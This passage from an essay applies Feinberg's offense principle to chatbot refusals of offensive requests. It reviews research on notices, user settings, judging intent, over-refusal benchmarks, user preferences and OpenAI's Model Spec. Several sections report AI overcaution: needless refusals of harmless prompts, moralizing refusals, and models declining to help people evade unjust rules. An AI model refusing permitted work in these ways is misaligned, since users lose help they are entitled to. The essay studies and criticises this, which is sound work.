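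In the same logs, most rewording appears innocent. Users edited their story requests constantly, and changed the plot more than anything else. Even where the models had refused nothing, users made 1.54 times as many versions of their explicit stories as of their other ones, apparently because they were interested in the story. A chatbot therefore shouldn't treat a second attempt as a sign of bad faith.

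A user can also explain why he is asking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated users with innocent aims whose first request sounded harmful, such as a marketing student who asks how to impersonate a celebrity online. Across 14 models, the first answers supplied 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the information these users needed. When they explained their purpose, the total reached 37.0 to 75.2 percent. When they only reworded the request, complained or said things like "I see", the total rose by 4.6 to 19.9 percentage points.

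With the explanations, every model also gave harmful answers in more of the conversations, so a company can't simply believe whatever users tell it. The risk is much smaller when a user asks for a dark joke, because lying about his reasons would get him only the joke.

Explaining a request can also make refusal more likely. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more often when the prompt began by claiming the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the introduction didn't remove the effect. One model, Apertus, refused 34 of 200 requests about sexual material with the original lawyer's introduction and 57 with a reworded one.

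Some users can't tell what to change after a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts and found that 23 percent of the refusals offered no reason. Another 70 percent gave a moral reason, from which a user learns that his request was wrong but may not learn which part. But about 55 percent of the refusals offered other help, and 39 percent actually provided some.

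Because those prompts were harmful, refusals of merely offensive requests may look different, but they should at least be easier to explain. From "I'd rather not joke about stillbirth, but I can do undertakers", the user learns what the problem was and what he can have instead. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Let Them Down Easy!*, that partial help cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

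A chatbot that only repeats its refusal gives the user no new information. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the conversation stalled and the user either escalated or stopped.

Even successful rewording may be tiresome. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that revising prompts predicted that a student would drift away from ChatGPT. Answers in which ChatGPT declined before attempting the task did at least as much damage as outright errors. The sample was small, and many of those answers were about what ChatGPT couldn't do, not policy refusals. Still, the study gives some reason to think that the 588 lost turns in the invented example would annoy people.

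### Notices

A warning makes offense easier to avoid without withholding the joke, provided the user can read it before seeing the joke. "This joke is about a dead child" is of little use directly above the joke, because many readers will take in both at once. The chatbot has to hide the joke until the user taps to reveal it, or ask first.

The notice should also be specific. "Some people may find this offensive" is true of nearly every dark joke, and a user who sees it fifty times will stop reading it.

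Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested notices in a pilot study at Google DeepMind, described in *Recourse for Reclamation*. They analyzed the responses of 27 volunteers from the company, who each chatted about identity with two versions of an early language model called Chinchilla. Both versions used Perspective API to score each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic. One version blocked every answer that scored 0.35 or more.

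The other version blocked only answers that scored 0.7 or more. For scores between 0.35 and 0.7, it quoted the worst phrases, listed their probable categories, such as insult or profanity, and let the user choose whether to see the answer. Users who chose to see it could then decide whether to filter similar answers in future.

The volunteers chose to see the answer every time. They relaxed the filter for later answers in 68.3 percent of cases, kept it in 14.5 percent and put off the decision in the rest. They rated this version 66.8 out of 100 for usability, against 58.9 for the fixed filter. Yet they felt less able to modify the chatbot's answers, perhaps because having a little control led them to expect more.

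The notice in the invented example would spare only those of the 20 people who stopped at it, and these volunteers are a poor guide to how many would. They came from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social side of technology, so they were probably curious about what the filter had caught. The researchers also set the thresholds so that the notice would appear often. And because the notice quoted the worst phrases, anyone who hates a particular slur would have read it before they could choose to avoid it.

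A notice can matter even if every user continues past it. A user who asks for a dark joke, learns that it is about a dead child and goes ahead anyway knows fairly well what she is choosing. If she then hates the joke, the Volenti standard applies to her much more clearly than it did when she first asked. This assumes that she read the notice, which is far from certain for someone used to clicking through cookie banners.

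### Settings and user-set tolerance

Settings can protect a user from the first exposure, which stopping and rewording the request can't do. If he tells the chatbot in advance that he never wants jokes about suicide, he doesn't have to read one before asking for something else. Settings also save turns for users who aren't easily disturbed. A horror writer can say once that gore is fine, and the chatbot then doesn't need to warn her each time it comes up.

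*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a detailed system of this kind for online posts. The user describes what he wants to avoid, and the system asks him to clarify if the description is vague. For example, if he wants to filter political content, it might ask whether he means all politics or only discussions of civilian casualties. He then says how distressing he finds the material and whether the filter should cover text, images or both.

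The system transforms an unwanted post instead of removing it, and it uses the user's answers to decide how. Users can also export their settings, so someone in a support group for eating disorders could share a filter she has already refined.

A chatbot could adapt its answers to a user's settings quite easily, since it writes them itself and doesn't have to edit anyone else's text. But settings only help people who know what will upset them and are willing to say so. A woman who has had a miscarriage would have to tell a company about it, or at least list miscarriage among the subjects she wants to avoid. Many users will never open the settings page, so the chatbot still needs sensible defaults.

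A general tolerance setting can also mislead the chatbot. A man who allows dark humor for a comedy script hasn't agreed to it in his mother's eulogy, just as the nurse agreed to read about maggots only for her work. The chatbot should treat the setting as evidence of what he wants, but give more weight to what he is doing at the moment.

A user's settings also aren't evidence about the people he writes to. Even if he has turned on obscene humor, his agent should turn down thirty caterers politely, because they may not enjoy it.

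## The motive behind a request

A chatbot can learn from a user's settings what he is willing to read, but not what he plans to do with the text. His plans matter under Feinberg's test because a spiteful motive weakens a person's claim to be allowed to offend others.

Suppose two men each play the trumpet badly for an hour every evening, one to practice for an audition and the other only to annoy the woman upstairs. The noise distresses her equally in both cases. But the first man's need to practice is a reason to let him play, while the second man's pleasure in annoying her deserves little or no weight. Spite therefore matters mainly because it removes what would otherwise excuse the offense. It can't justify a restriction by itself, because a spiteful man who plays in an empty building offends nobody.

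Spite can also make the offense feel worse. Cohen-Almagor recalls a taxi driver in Brisbane who unloaded his luggage, told him "I hate Jews" and drove off. The encounter took a few seconds, but he still remembered it vividly more than twenty years later. Another time he spent twenty minutes in the corner of a shop beside a man who was displaying a swastika and didn't know Cohen-Almagor was Jewish. He found that disturbing but not deeply offensive. The driver's wish to shock him probably explains much of the difference, although the driver also spoke to him directly.

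Spite can be a form of defiance rather than malice. Thomason (2020) argues in *I'll Show You* that to spite someone is to do something exactly because they told you not to, and that this is sometimes justified. If a president bans cartoons of himself, a user may want one purely because of the ban, and that hardly makes the cartoon less valuable. The only motive that should count against a request is a wish to hurt people.

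A kind motive doesn't always excuse offense. The American Law Institute (2015), which drafts summaries of American law, lists malice as one factor in deciding whether touching someone was offensive. But under its draft, a practical joker who expects his victim to be amused can still be liable.

### Cohen-Almagor's stricter version

Cohen-Almagor would restrict profound offense only if it is morally about as bad as physical harm. He thinks the case for restricting it is strongest when the speaker sets out to hurt a group that can't escape. Frank Collin said openly that he chose Skokie to spite and offend its Jews.

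Collin also wanted publicity, which is an ordinary reason to choose a venue. People protest against housing cuts outside the housing ministry because they will be noticed there. Cohen-Almagor accepts this but still thinks the desire for publicity shouldn't have been a reason to allow the march. That seems right, since the march would have drawn publicity by distressing the survivors.

He concedes, though, that neither intent nor unavoidability is necessary. A more careful politician would have kept his aim to himself, and the survivors would still have been deeply offended. The concession is sensible for Skokie, but it makes his version of the principle less strict than it looks. If a court thought the offense severe enough, it could restrict speech that people were able to avoid, even if the speaker denied any wish to offend.

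Even so, his version would allow nearly all private requests. A man who reads a crude joke about Catholicism on his own phone isn't trying to hurt any Catholics, and none of them has to read it.

### Whose motive counts

In Feinberg's bus examples, the person who does something offensive is also the one who decided to do it. With a chatbot, the requester wants the text, the operator may have built a product to produce it, and the developer trained the model that writes it.

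The developer's motive, to make a product people will pay for, is usually the same for every request, so it can't help separate good requests from bad ones. An operator's motive can be more revealing. If a company builds a tool for content moderators, a user who asks it about slurs is very probably a moderator. If another company builds a service that sends anonymous abuse to people's former partners, the product's purpose is spiteful, and the developer has a good reason to cut the service off without examining each customer's motive.

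In an ordinary chat, the requester's motive matters most, because he decides who else will read the words. The model's own motive, if it has one, matters little. It would presumably be much the same whether a novelist or a bully had asked, so it can't explain why one request is worse than the other. When a chatbot insults a user who didn't ask for it, that is reason enough for the developer to fix the problem, whether or not the model "meant" the insult.

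### One list, four people

Suppose four people each ask a chatbot for twenty slurs against Roma people, with their meanings, and all get the same list.

The first is a content moderator who removes abusive comments from a newspaper's website. Her job requires her to read and recognize the slurs. If she misses one, Roma readers will see it, so giving her the list probably reduces the total offense.

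A novelist might ask a chatbot for offensive words so that a hostile neighbor in 1970s Hungary sounds right. Replacing the words with asterisks would ruin the scene, which is meant to show how they affect people. Readers will come across two or three of them, and anyone who dislikes the scene can close the book.

A Roma woman's new colleagues keep laughing as they use a word she doesn't know. The list may well upset her more than it would upset the other three, but she has chosen to read it, and she has a better claim than anyone to know what people are calling her. If a chatbot refused in order to spare her feelings, she would still be the only person in the office who didn't know what the word meant.

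The fourth man wants to push a slur through the letterbox of the Roma family next door every morning. The family hasn't agreed to read it and can't avoid its own letterbox, and the list is useful to him only because it will upset them. Nearly every factor in Feinberg's test counts against his request, even though it produces the same words as the other men's requests.

He also needs the list least. One slur is enough for him, and he almost certainly knows one already, whereas the moderator needs the ones she has never seen. Refusing everybody would make things much harder for the other three and barely inconvenience him. He would gain more if the chatbot wrote the notes for him, and it should refuse to do that, just as it should refuse to write the limerick meant to humiliate Dana in the office group chat.

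### How well models judge context and intent

In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to teach models about context. They had GPT-3.5 invent speakers, listeners and situations for about 11,600 potentially offensive statements, and explain what each statement would imply in that context. In one of their examples, "your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student but can be an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague.

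For a harder test, they collected remarks from a website where people report subtle slights, and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless and an offensive setting for each. For example, "That's a good girl" is harmless when a parent says it to a daughter, but not when a male boss says it to an employee. The test used 344 combinations of remark and setting on which three human judges agreed.

Labeling every remark offensive would have scored 50 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 55.2 percent, and nearly all its mistakes were labeling remarks offensive when the judges did not. A model the researchers trained with the settings scored 66.5 percent, while a version without them scored 50. The researchers picked remarks that depend heavily on context, so the results show that context can reverse a judgment but don't measure how often it does.

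In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests and tested them on 20 models. The three requests in each set asked for the same task, one with an innocent purpose, one with an ambiguous purpose and one with a malicious purpose. The models were more likely to stay safe across all three versions when the subject was hate and harassment than when it was dangerous substances or private data. This is mildly encouraging for the slur list, though each subject made up only a small share of the 115 sets.

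Models did worse on ambiguous requests. The researchers worded each one five ways, and on average a model answered all five safely only 53 percent of the time. In 25 percent of cases, some wordings got a safe answer and others did not. Missing the risk explained only part of the problem, because when the researchers later showed models the same requests and asked how to handle them, some recognized that they should have held back.

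*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers do better if their training includes working out the user's underlying intent. But a bare request for a list of slurs contains almost no evidence of intent, so a classifier can infer little about it unless the user provides more context.

In the simulated conversations in *Useless but Safe?*, models gave more useful answers when users explained their purpose. When Zheng and colleagues stated the innocent purpose in the first message, the models provided 25.1 to 72.1 percent of the information users needed, much more than without it. Later in a conversation, an answer to a user who explained his purpose was 16.4 percentage points more useful than that model's average answer. If the user protested at the refusal instead, the answer was 7.1 points less useful than average and no safer. An honest user who gets annoyed is therefore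 likely to get less help than one who calmly explains himself.

### A purpose that anyone can invent

The man with the letterbox can type "I'm a content moderator" as easily as the moderator can. Believing everyone who says this protects nobody, but ignoring the claim means treating the moderator as a liar.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the list and 50 of them are harassers. If 60 percent of the honest users and 60 percent of the harassers say they are moderators, 5 percent of the people making that claim are harassers, the same share as among everyone who asked. The claim is evidence of good faith only if honest users are more likely to make it than harassers are. Once harassers learn that it works, they may become the more likely group to make it, because honest users such as the novelist and the Roma woman have no reason to say they are moderators.

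A stated bad purpose is much better evidence of motive than a stated good one. Hardly anyone who wants slurs for a novel pretends to want them for a note to a neighbor. Some harassers will say what they are planning because they are angry or careless, and the chatbot should generally believe them.

A chatbot could assume good faith when only offense is at stake. In its published rules, OpenAI similarly tells its models to "assume best intentions". Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* defends a related view about free speech, that society may balance expression against harm but should give expression firm priority over mere offense. Assuming good faith is also practical because honest users don't have to explain themselves and no one gains by lying about their motives.

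But if the chatbot is wrong, the family next door suffers without having agreed to the risk. So the chatbot should drop the assumption when it has evidence against it. If the man has just spent ten minutes ranting about his Roma neighbors, the chatbot shouldn't treat his next request as though it knew nothing about him.

The chatbot could also ask a question. The 2026 benchmark *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* supports this in its grading rule for requests with ambiguous intent, which counts a clarifying question as appropriate and a complete refusal as over-refusal. But asking "Why do you want this?" will catch only careless liars, and the Roma woman may not want to discuss her ethnicity and her colleagues with a chatbot. A better question would improve the answer, such as whether the user wants current slang or words from a particular period. The moderator and the novelist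 would then each get a more useful list without having to prove anything.

The most reliable way to judge the motive is to look at where the words will go. An agent about to post a comment or send a message has access to the destination, so it doesn't have to rely on what users say about themselves. In a chat window, the user can copy the text anywhere, but the form of the text often suggests how it will be used. For example, a glossary of offensive terms with their origins and meanings would suit a moderator or novelist more than a harasser, who would have more use for twenty insults addressed to "you".

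When a request is ambiguous, the glossary is therefore the better response. Uppaal and colleagues found some support for this approach, although most of the requests they tested concerned harm. When models turned an ambiguous request into a safer task and answered that task in detail, 19 percent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52 percent when they answered the original request directly and 58 percent when they gave vague, general answers. The harasser can still copy a slur from the glossary, but he gains very little that he didn't already have.

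### Suspicion about offense and about serious harm

In one way, motive matters more for offense than for harm. A poison is just as deadly if the person who made it was only curious, whereas a slur can be an insult or part of a dictionary entry, depending on why someone uses it. Even so, there is reason to give motive less weight when only offense is at stake. The chatbot can usually only suspect what the user's motive is, and how much a suspicion should count depends on what would happen if it were correct.

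Let *V* be the value of the answer to an honest user, *D* the damage a malicious user would do with it, and *p* the chance that this user is malicious. Refusing is worthwhile only if *p* × *D* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *V*, which means *p* must exceed *V* / (*V* + *D*).

If misusing the slur list would be ten times as bad as disappointing an honest user, the chatbot should refuse only when the chance of malice is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, and misuse would be ten million times as bad as disappointing an honest user, a chance of about one in ten million is enough to justify refusing. These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would bring the two thresholds close together. *D* should include only the damage the answer adds, which is small when the harasser already knows a slur.

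An unverifiable motive should therefore weigh less for offense than for serious harm. For the same reason, "I'm a moderator" can be good enough for a list of slurs even though "I'm a chemist" isn't good enough for a nerve agent. But spite that the user has admitted, or that is obvious from the request, makes *p* very high, so it can justify a refusal even when the damage would be modest.

Roma people could fairly reply that this sum treats each answer separately, while they have to live with all the mistakes. One note through the letterbox is an insult, but a note every morning for a year might make a family afraid to open their own front door, which is a harm in Feinberg's sense. *D* is then much larger, so a much weaker suspicion would justify refusing. The chatbot would probably have stronger evidence than that if the man were asking for his thirtieth note to the same address.

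## What a refusal costs

The figure used so far for what honest users lose when a chatbot refuses was invented. The actual loss, both to the user and to everyone else, varies enormously between requests that sound equally rude. Besides not getting the text, the user may take offense at the refusal itself.

### What offensive material is good for

If a chatbot declines a man's request for a crude joke about Catholicism, he misses a moment of amusement. A comedian writing an act about her own miscarriage would lose help with her livelihood, and possibly with her grief. Under Feinberg's test, she has the stronger claim because the act is more central to her life.

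The loss also depends on what the user can do without the chatbot. The man probably remembers a few jokes about priests from school. A woman who receives a sexual insult in a language she can't read may have no other quick way to find out what it means. She would lose far more from a refusal than he would, although the insult is much nastier than any joke he had in mind.

Other people often benefit from an answer too. A history teacher who wants her pupils to understand Nazi propaganda needs the offensive words, because a cleaned-up poster would make it seem milder than it was. Moderators use lists of slurs to filter them out for everyone else.

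Satire is harder to tone down, since giving offense is often how it works. As Simpson explains, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that satire and some kinds of protest offend by nature, so the offense can't be removed without losing the speech. Feinberg largely agreed, writing that "no degree of offensiveness in the expressed opinion itself" could override the case for free expression. He allowed limits only on the manner in which an opinion is expressed, and was more optimistic than Dworkin that the law could distinguish that manner from the opinion itself.

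Suppose a user asks for a foul-mouthed sketch in which a bishop hides evidence of child abuse. If the chatbot takes out the swearing, it mainly changes the manner. If it makes the bishop merely forgetful, it changes the opinion, and the user no longer has a sketch about a cover-up. A company that wants milder output should therefore cut the swearing before it touches the plot. (Cohen, with his jacket, would have objected to both.)

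Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, develops an idea of Mill's and treats the offense itself as a benefit. People who hear their convictions attacked can test them, so he sees "outrage and disturbance" as healthy signs. Simpson answers that this benefit needn't always outweigh the distress. Waldron's argument also gives little support to the man's private joke, because no believer will read it and reconsider.

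### Counting needless refusals

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a chatbot prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and counting how many it declines. An early test, XSTest (2023), has 250 safe prompts, including "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that across the 32 models OR-Bench compared, safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and by over-refusal gave the same order. Developers at that time seemed to make models safer largely by accepting more needless refusals.

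Recent models do much better on this kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmless and harmful prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested the models through its developer interface (API) without standing instructions, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with the site's own instructions.

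| Model | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts handled safely, API | Harmful prompts handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available | 97.09% | not available |

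With the site's instructions, Fable 5.1 handled almost five more of every hundred harmful prompts safely and refused about one harmless prompt in 300, which is a good trade. Fable 5.1 also beat Sonnet 5 on both measures on claude.ai, so a safer model needn't refuse more harmless requests. But if users sent ten million such harmless prompts a day, a 0.34 percent refusal rate would mean 34,000 refusals a day.

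Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in the finished product, which can block far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested the earlier Fable 5. In *RefusalBench* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 12 harmless biology prompts five times each, and it refused 91.7 percent of the time. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 percent of the full set, which also included borderline prompts. Amazon Nova Pro also refused 0.6 percent at first, but 86.7 percent when the researchers framed the prompts differently.

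A company may reasonably accept many needless refusals to avoid helping with a biological weapon, because the possible damage is so great, but that reason doesn't justify refusing to write a dirty joke.

Over-refusal rates also don't measure what users lose because of the policy itself. Refusals that follow a company's own policy don't count, so a company that banned every joke about religion could have its chatbot refuse them all and still score zero. Changes to a company's published rules may therefore matter more to users than its score. Anthropic's test prompts cover areas such as illegal drugs and violent extremism, so a rate near zero is little evidence of how often Claude declines crude jokes.

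### What users prefer

Needless refusals matter less if users don't mind them. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied how users react to refusals, using 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On this site, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite the model's limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was right on 88 percent of the labeled answers he had held back for testing.

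Normal answers won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. The figure for normal answers is low because they mostly faced each other and many comparisons ended in a tie. Technical refusals won 13 percent of their comparisons with normal answers, and ethical refusals won 4 percent.

Pasch suggests that users find ethical refusals patronizing. That may well be right, but the quality of the other model's answer may also matter. If one model refuses to give today's gold price because it lacks current data and the other makes one up, a sensible user might prefer the refusal. An ethical refusal has no similar advantage when the other model tells the joke the user asked for.

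Most of the prompts that drew ethical refusals were not very alarming. OpenAI's moderation tool left 70 percent of them unflagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7 percent of the time on unflagged prompts and 11 percent on flagged ones. Users seemed more tolerant of refusals on prompts flagged as hateful (17 percent) than on those flagged as sexual (5 percent), but there were only about forty prompts of each kind, so these rates represent roughly seven wins and two wins.

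Users minded much less when the model voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task. These answers won 27 percent of the time against normal ones. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, perhaps because they more often gave a reason or offered an alternative.

These votes measure only what the requester wants. If a man asks for an abusive note to his neighbors, his disappointment at a refusal is a poor argument for writing it, and the votes don't include the neighbors' views. People who compare chatbots may also be unusually impatient with refusals, and all the comparisons predate today's models.

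A user who is refused can try another chatbot, but may get a worse answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* uses data from the same site, since renamed LMArena. It found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but refused more often. So a strict chatbot's popularity doesn't show that its users like the strictness, since they may put up with it because the other answers are good.

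### Can a refusal give offense?

Users may dislike refusals partly because of the way chatbots refuse. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) used discourse analysis, the close study of language in context, to examine a collection of chatbot refusals of "unsafe" requests. She looked for words used to express judgment and for the relationship they set up between chatbot and user.

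Zappavigna found that chatbots tend to open refusals with an apology, then move from the request to moral and taboo behavior in general, and advise the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". The user gets moral advice instead of the requested text. Her analysis didn't measure how people react to this language, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that most refusals gave a moral reason.

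Opening with an apology probably does little to soften a lecture. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots may not be the kind of agents that can apologize, and calls their apologies "bullshit". Even a reader who finds that too harsh might doubt the sincerity of an "I'm sorry" followed by a lecture.

If a Roma woman asks a chatbot to explain what her colleagues are calling her, and it apologizes and tells her that it is important to treat all communities with respect, she could easily take offense. On Feinberg's test her offense would count, because she never agreed to a lecture and had read it before she could avoid it. The same applies to a man who asks for a joke about the Pope and gets a lecture instead. He consented only to the joke, so the refusal may cause more offense that counts than the joke would have.

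But the offense is usually slight. A two-sentence lecture is closer to Feinberg's mosquito bite than to the picnickers on the bus. It is more like a failure of consideration, because it treats her as a suspected racist without any evidence. It is rarely an insult in Simester and von Hirsch's sense, since nobody means it to demean her.

But hardly anything weighs in favor of moralizing. A chatbot that must decline a request can do so without lecturing, so Feinberg's standard of alternative opportunities counts heavily against the lecture. The style of a refusal does matter to users. The paper *As an AI language model, I cannot* compared brief, factual, diverting and opinionated refusals, and found that participants perceived them significantly differently.

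### Rules that deserve to be broken

A refusal can do harm even when the request involves breaking a rule. Suppose a housing association bans "offensive" garden signs but enforces the ban against only one family, and the family asks a chatbot how to word a sign to get around the ban. An ordinary over-refusal test wouldn't cover this request, because the family does want to evade a rule. Whether the chatbot should help depends on whether the rule deserves to be obeyed.

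*Blind Refusal* tests similar requests, though not specifically about offense. Pattison and colleagues had an AI model write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was fair, for comparison. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and families. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

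The researchers put the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families and had GPT-5.4 classify the answers. When the rule was defective, the models declined to help 75.4 percent of the time. They helped more often in these cases than with requests to evade fair rules (24.6 percent compared with 4.2 percent), so they took some account of the difference. Danger explains only some of the refusals, since the models still declined 59.6 percent of the time when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

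Grok 4 helped people evade defective rules more often than any other model, 58.0 percent of the time, but it also helped them evade fair rules 33.5 percent of the time. It was more permissive than the others but no better at telling defective rules from fair ones. GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning switched off, helped people evade defective rules only 7.7 percent of the time.

The 75.4 percent figure is easy to misread because it includes answers that offered sympathy, alternatives or legal channels but didn't help with the evasion. A tenant might be better off with a good complaint letter than with a trick for evading the rule, but the study would count an answer that offered only the letter as a refusal. The journalist probably has no complaints office to write to, so he loses much more. The researchers also kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice.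 In real use, a chatbot gets only one side of a dispute, and a tenant may make a landlord's rule sound sillier than it is.

In more than half of their refusals, the models had considered whether the rule deserved compliance and still declined, which is harder to excuse. In these cases, the user learns that his complaint may be justified but gets no help. Human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 counted too many refusals this way, so the true share is probably lower.

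Pattison and colleagues point to a wider harm from refusals. People used to share advice about bad rules on public forums, where anyone could find it later. If they ask chatbots privately instead and the chatbots decline, that archive stops growing. Something similar could happen to rude jokes and protest slogans, though people seem unlikely to forget how to write them.

### Simpson's backfiring problem

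All these losses fall on people who wanted the material. Simpson argues that restrictions on offense can also be bad for the people they are meant to protect, because they encourage people to take offense.

He first distinguishes raw offense from processed offense. Raw offense is an immediate aversion that takes no thought. Processed offense lasts longer and depends on what the person thinks the event meant. In one of his examples, Bill sees a picture of a face maimed by a gunshot. Bill recoils wherever he sees it, but he is less likely to stay aggrieved if he found it in a book he chose to read about the horrors of war than if it appeared in his Facebook feed.

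Simpson also distinguishes downstream responses, which deal with offense once it arises, from upstream ones, which make it less common in the first place. Philosophers of law mostly discuss downstream responses, such as bans and penalties, and treat the amount of offense in a society as fixed. Simpson thinks the downstream response affects what happens upstream:

1. Raw offense either fades or hardens into processed offense, depending on how the person interprets it.
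2. Shared ideas about what is tolerable guide that interpretation.
3. The law helps to form those shared ideas.
4. A law that restricts conduct for being offensive tells people that their feelings of offense deserve special concern.
5. So such laws tend to make processed offense more common, and with it the loss of liberty that Feinberg wanted to prevent.

Simpson calls this the Backfiring Problem. It can arise even when nobody pretends to be upset, because a person already brooding over a remark is nudged toward indignation.

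Noise laws don't seem to make people more sensitive to noise, but Simpson explains why laws against offense might make people more easily offended. A piercing noise annoys people in almost any culture, whereas what counts as offensive varies a great deal, so the law can influence it more. This seems plausible for a cartoon of a prophet but less convincing for a man eating vomit on a bus.

The first three steps are empirical claims, and Simpson accepts that evidence could count against any of them, but he doesn't test them himself. For the first two he offers examples and cites research by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which suggests that teaching strongly shapes what people find disgusting. For the third he relies on legal theory and on cases such as smoking, which he says strict regulation has made seedy and shameful. That example shows law changing how people see an act, but his argument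 depends on law changing how seriously people take their own feelings. Even if all three claims are true, they show only the direction of the effect. Simpson admits in a footnote that a law might still deter more offense than it creates.

### From the law to a chatbot

A chatbot could in some ways spread this message more effectively than a statute, because few people read indecency laws, while a chatbot gives its reasons when someone asks for something, often in the moral language that Zappavigna describes. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track refusals on more than 400 social issues. They think that refusals subtly shape public discourse.

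But Simpson's argument concerns people who already feel raw offense and haven't yet decided what to make of it, and they usually aren't the ones who see a refusal. A man who asks for a joke about Catholicism isn't offended by it, and his devout aunt, who might be, never sees the chatbot refuse. He is more likely to conclude that the chatbot is prim, or to want the joke more because he can't have it. Refusals are also rare in ordinary use, and people may attribute them to a company's concern for its reputation, which carries less authority than a law.

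The mechanism better fits some other things that chatbots do. If a woman describes a colleague's clumsy compliment and asks whether she should be offended, the chatbot's answer could directly affect whether her irritation fades or hardens. A notice may have a similar but smaller effect. Someone who reads that a joke about an undertaker "may be distressing" learns that distress is a normal reaction. This is another reason for a notice to name only the subject.

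A company could test this idea by giving some users moralizing refusals and others plain ones for several months, then having both groups rate the same jokes and asking them a day later whether any still bothered them. Until someone does this, Simpson's argument is a weak reason to expect that refusals make users easier to offend, though it is still a fairly good reason not to moralize.

Feinberg also has a good reply to Simpson. Feinberg requires bans to be effective, and a ban that caused more offense than it prevented would not be. Simpson concedes that somebody could accept his whole argument about backfiring and still endorse the principle as written. But his argument could reduce the number of bans that the principle can justify.

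Another reply is that some sensitivity is worth encouraging. Simpson says that if laws against sexual harassment make victims readier to feel aggrieved, that is good, because harassment is a serious wrong. He doubts that this helps with religious satire, since people disagree deeply about whether it wrongs anyone. But Feinberg's test would rarely support refusing satire. It mostly supports refusing to force things on people who can't get away from them, and far fewer people would object to that. If a chatbot declines to send obscene limericks to thirty caterers and explains that the caterers didn't ask for them, the user learns something about consent, but not whether limericks are tolerable. If it instead calls the limericks "inappropriate", it encourages the attitude Simpson is worried about.

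## What AI companies' published rules say about offensive content

When a chatbot won't write a crude joke about Catholicism, the user can't tell from the refusal whether the company bans such jokes or the model made a mistake. Companies publish rules partly so that users can find out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that publishing how models should behave helps people tell whether a behavior is intended by the company or a mistake. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is the easiest set of rules to compare with Feinberg's test because it pairs short rules with sample requests and answers.

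The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the document is now organized around five values. The model should serve what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and act with care. Avoiding offense isn't one of the five, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The wording of the rules on offensive content below comes from the October 27, 2025 version.

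### Hard rules and defaults

OpenAI (2025) gave every rule a level of authority. Root rules were the same for everyone, and nobody could override them in a conversation. Only OpenAI could change system rules, which could vary with the product or the user's age. OpenAI called both kinds hard rules. Most other rules were defaults, which operators and users could change. Overriding a user-level default took an explicit instruction, whereas a hint was enough to override a guideline. For example, someone who asked for a realistic pirate had implicitly agreed to swearing.

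Defaults work much like Feinberg's Volenti standard, since the user can waive them. The two levels differ in how clearly the user has to waive them. That is sensible, because hardly anyone who asks a chatbot to play a pirate will be shocked when it swears, but a user who complains about his day hasn't invited it to insult him.

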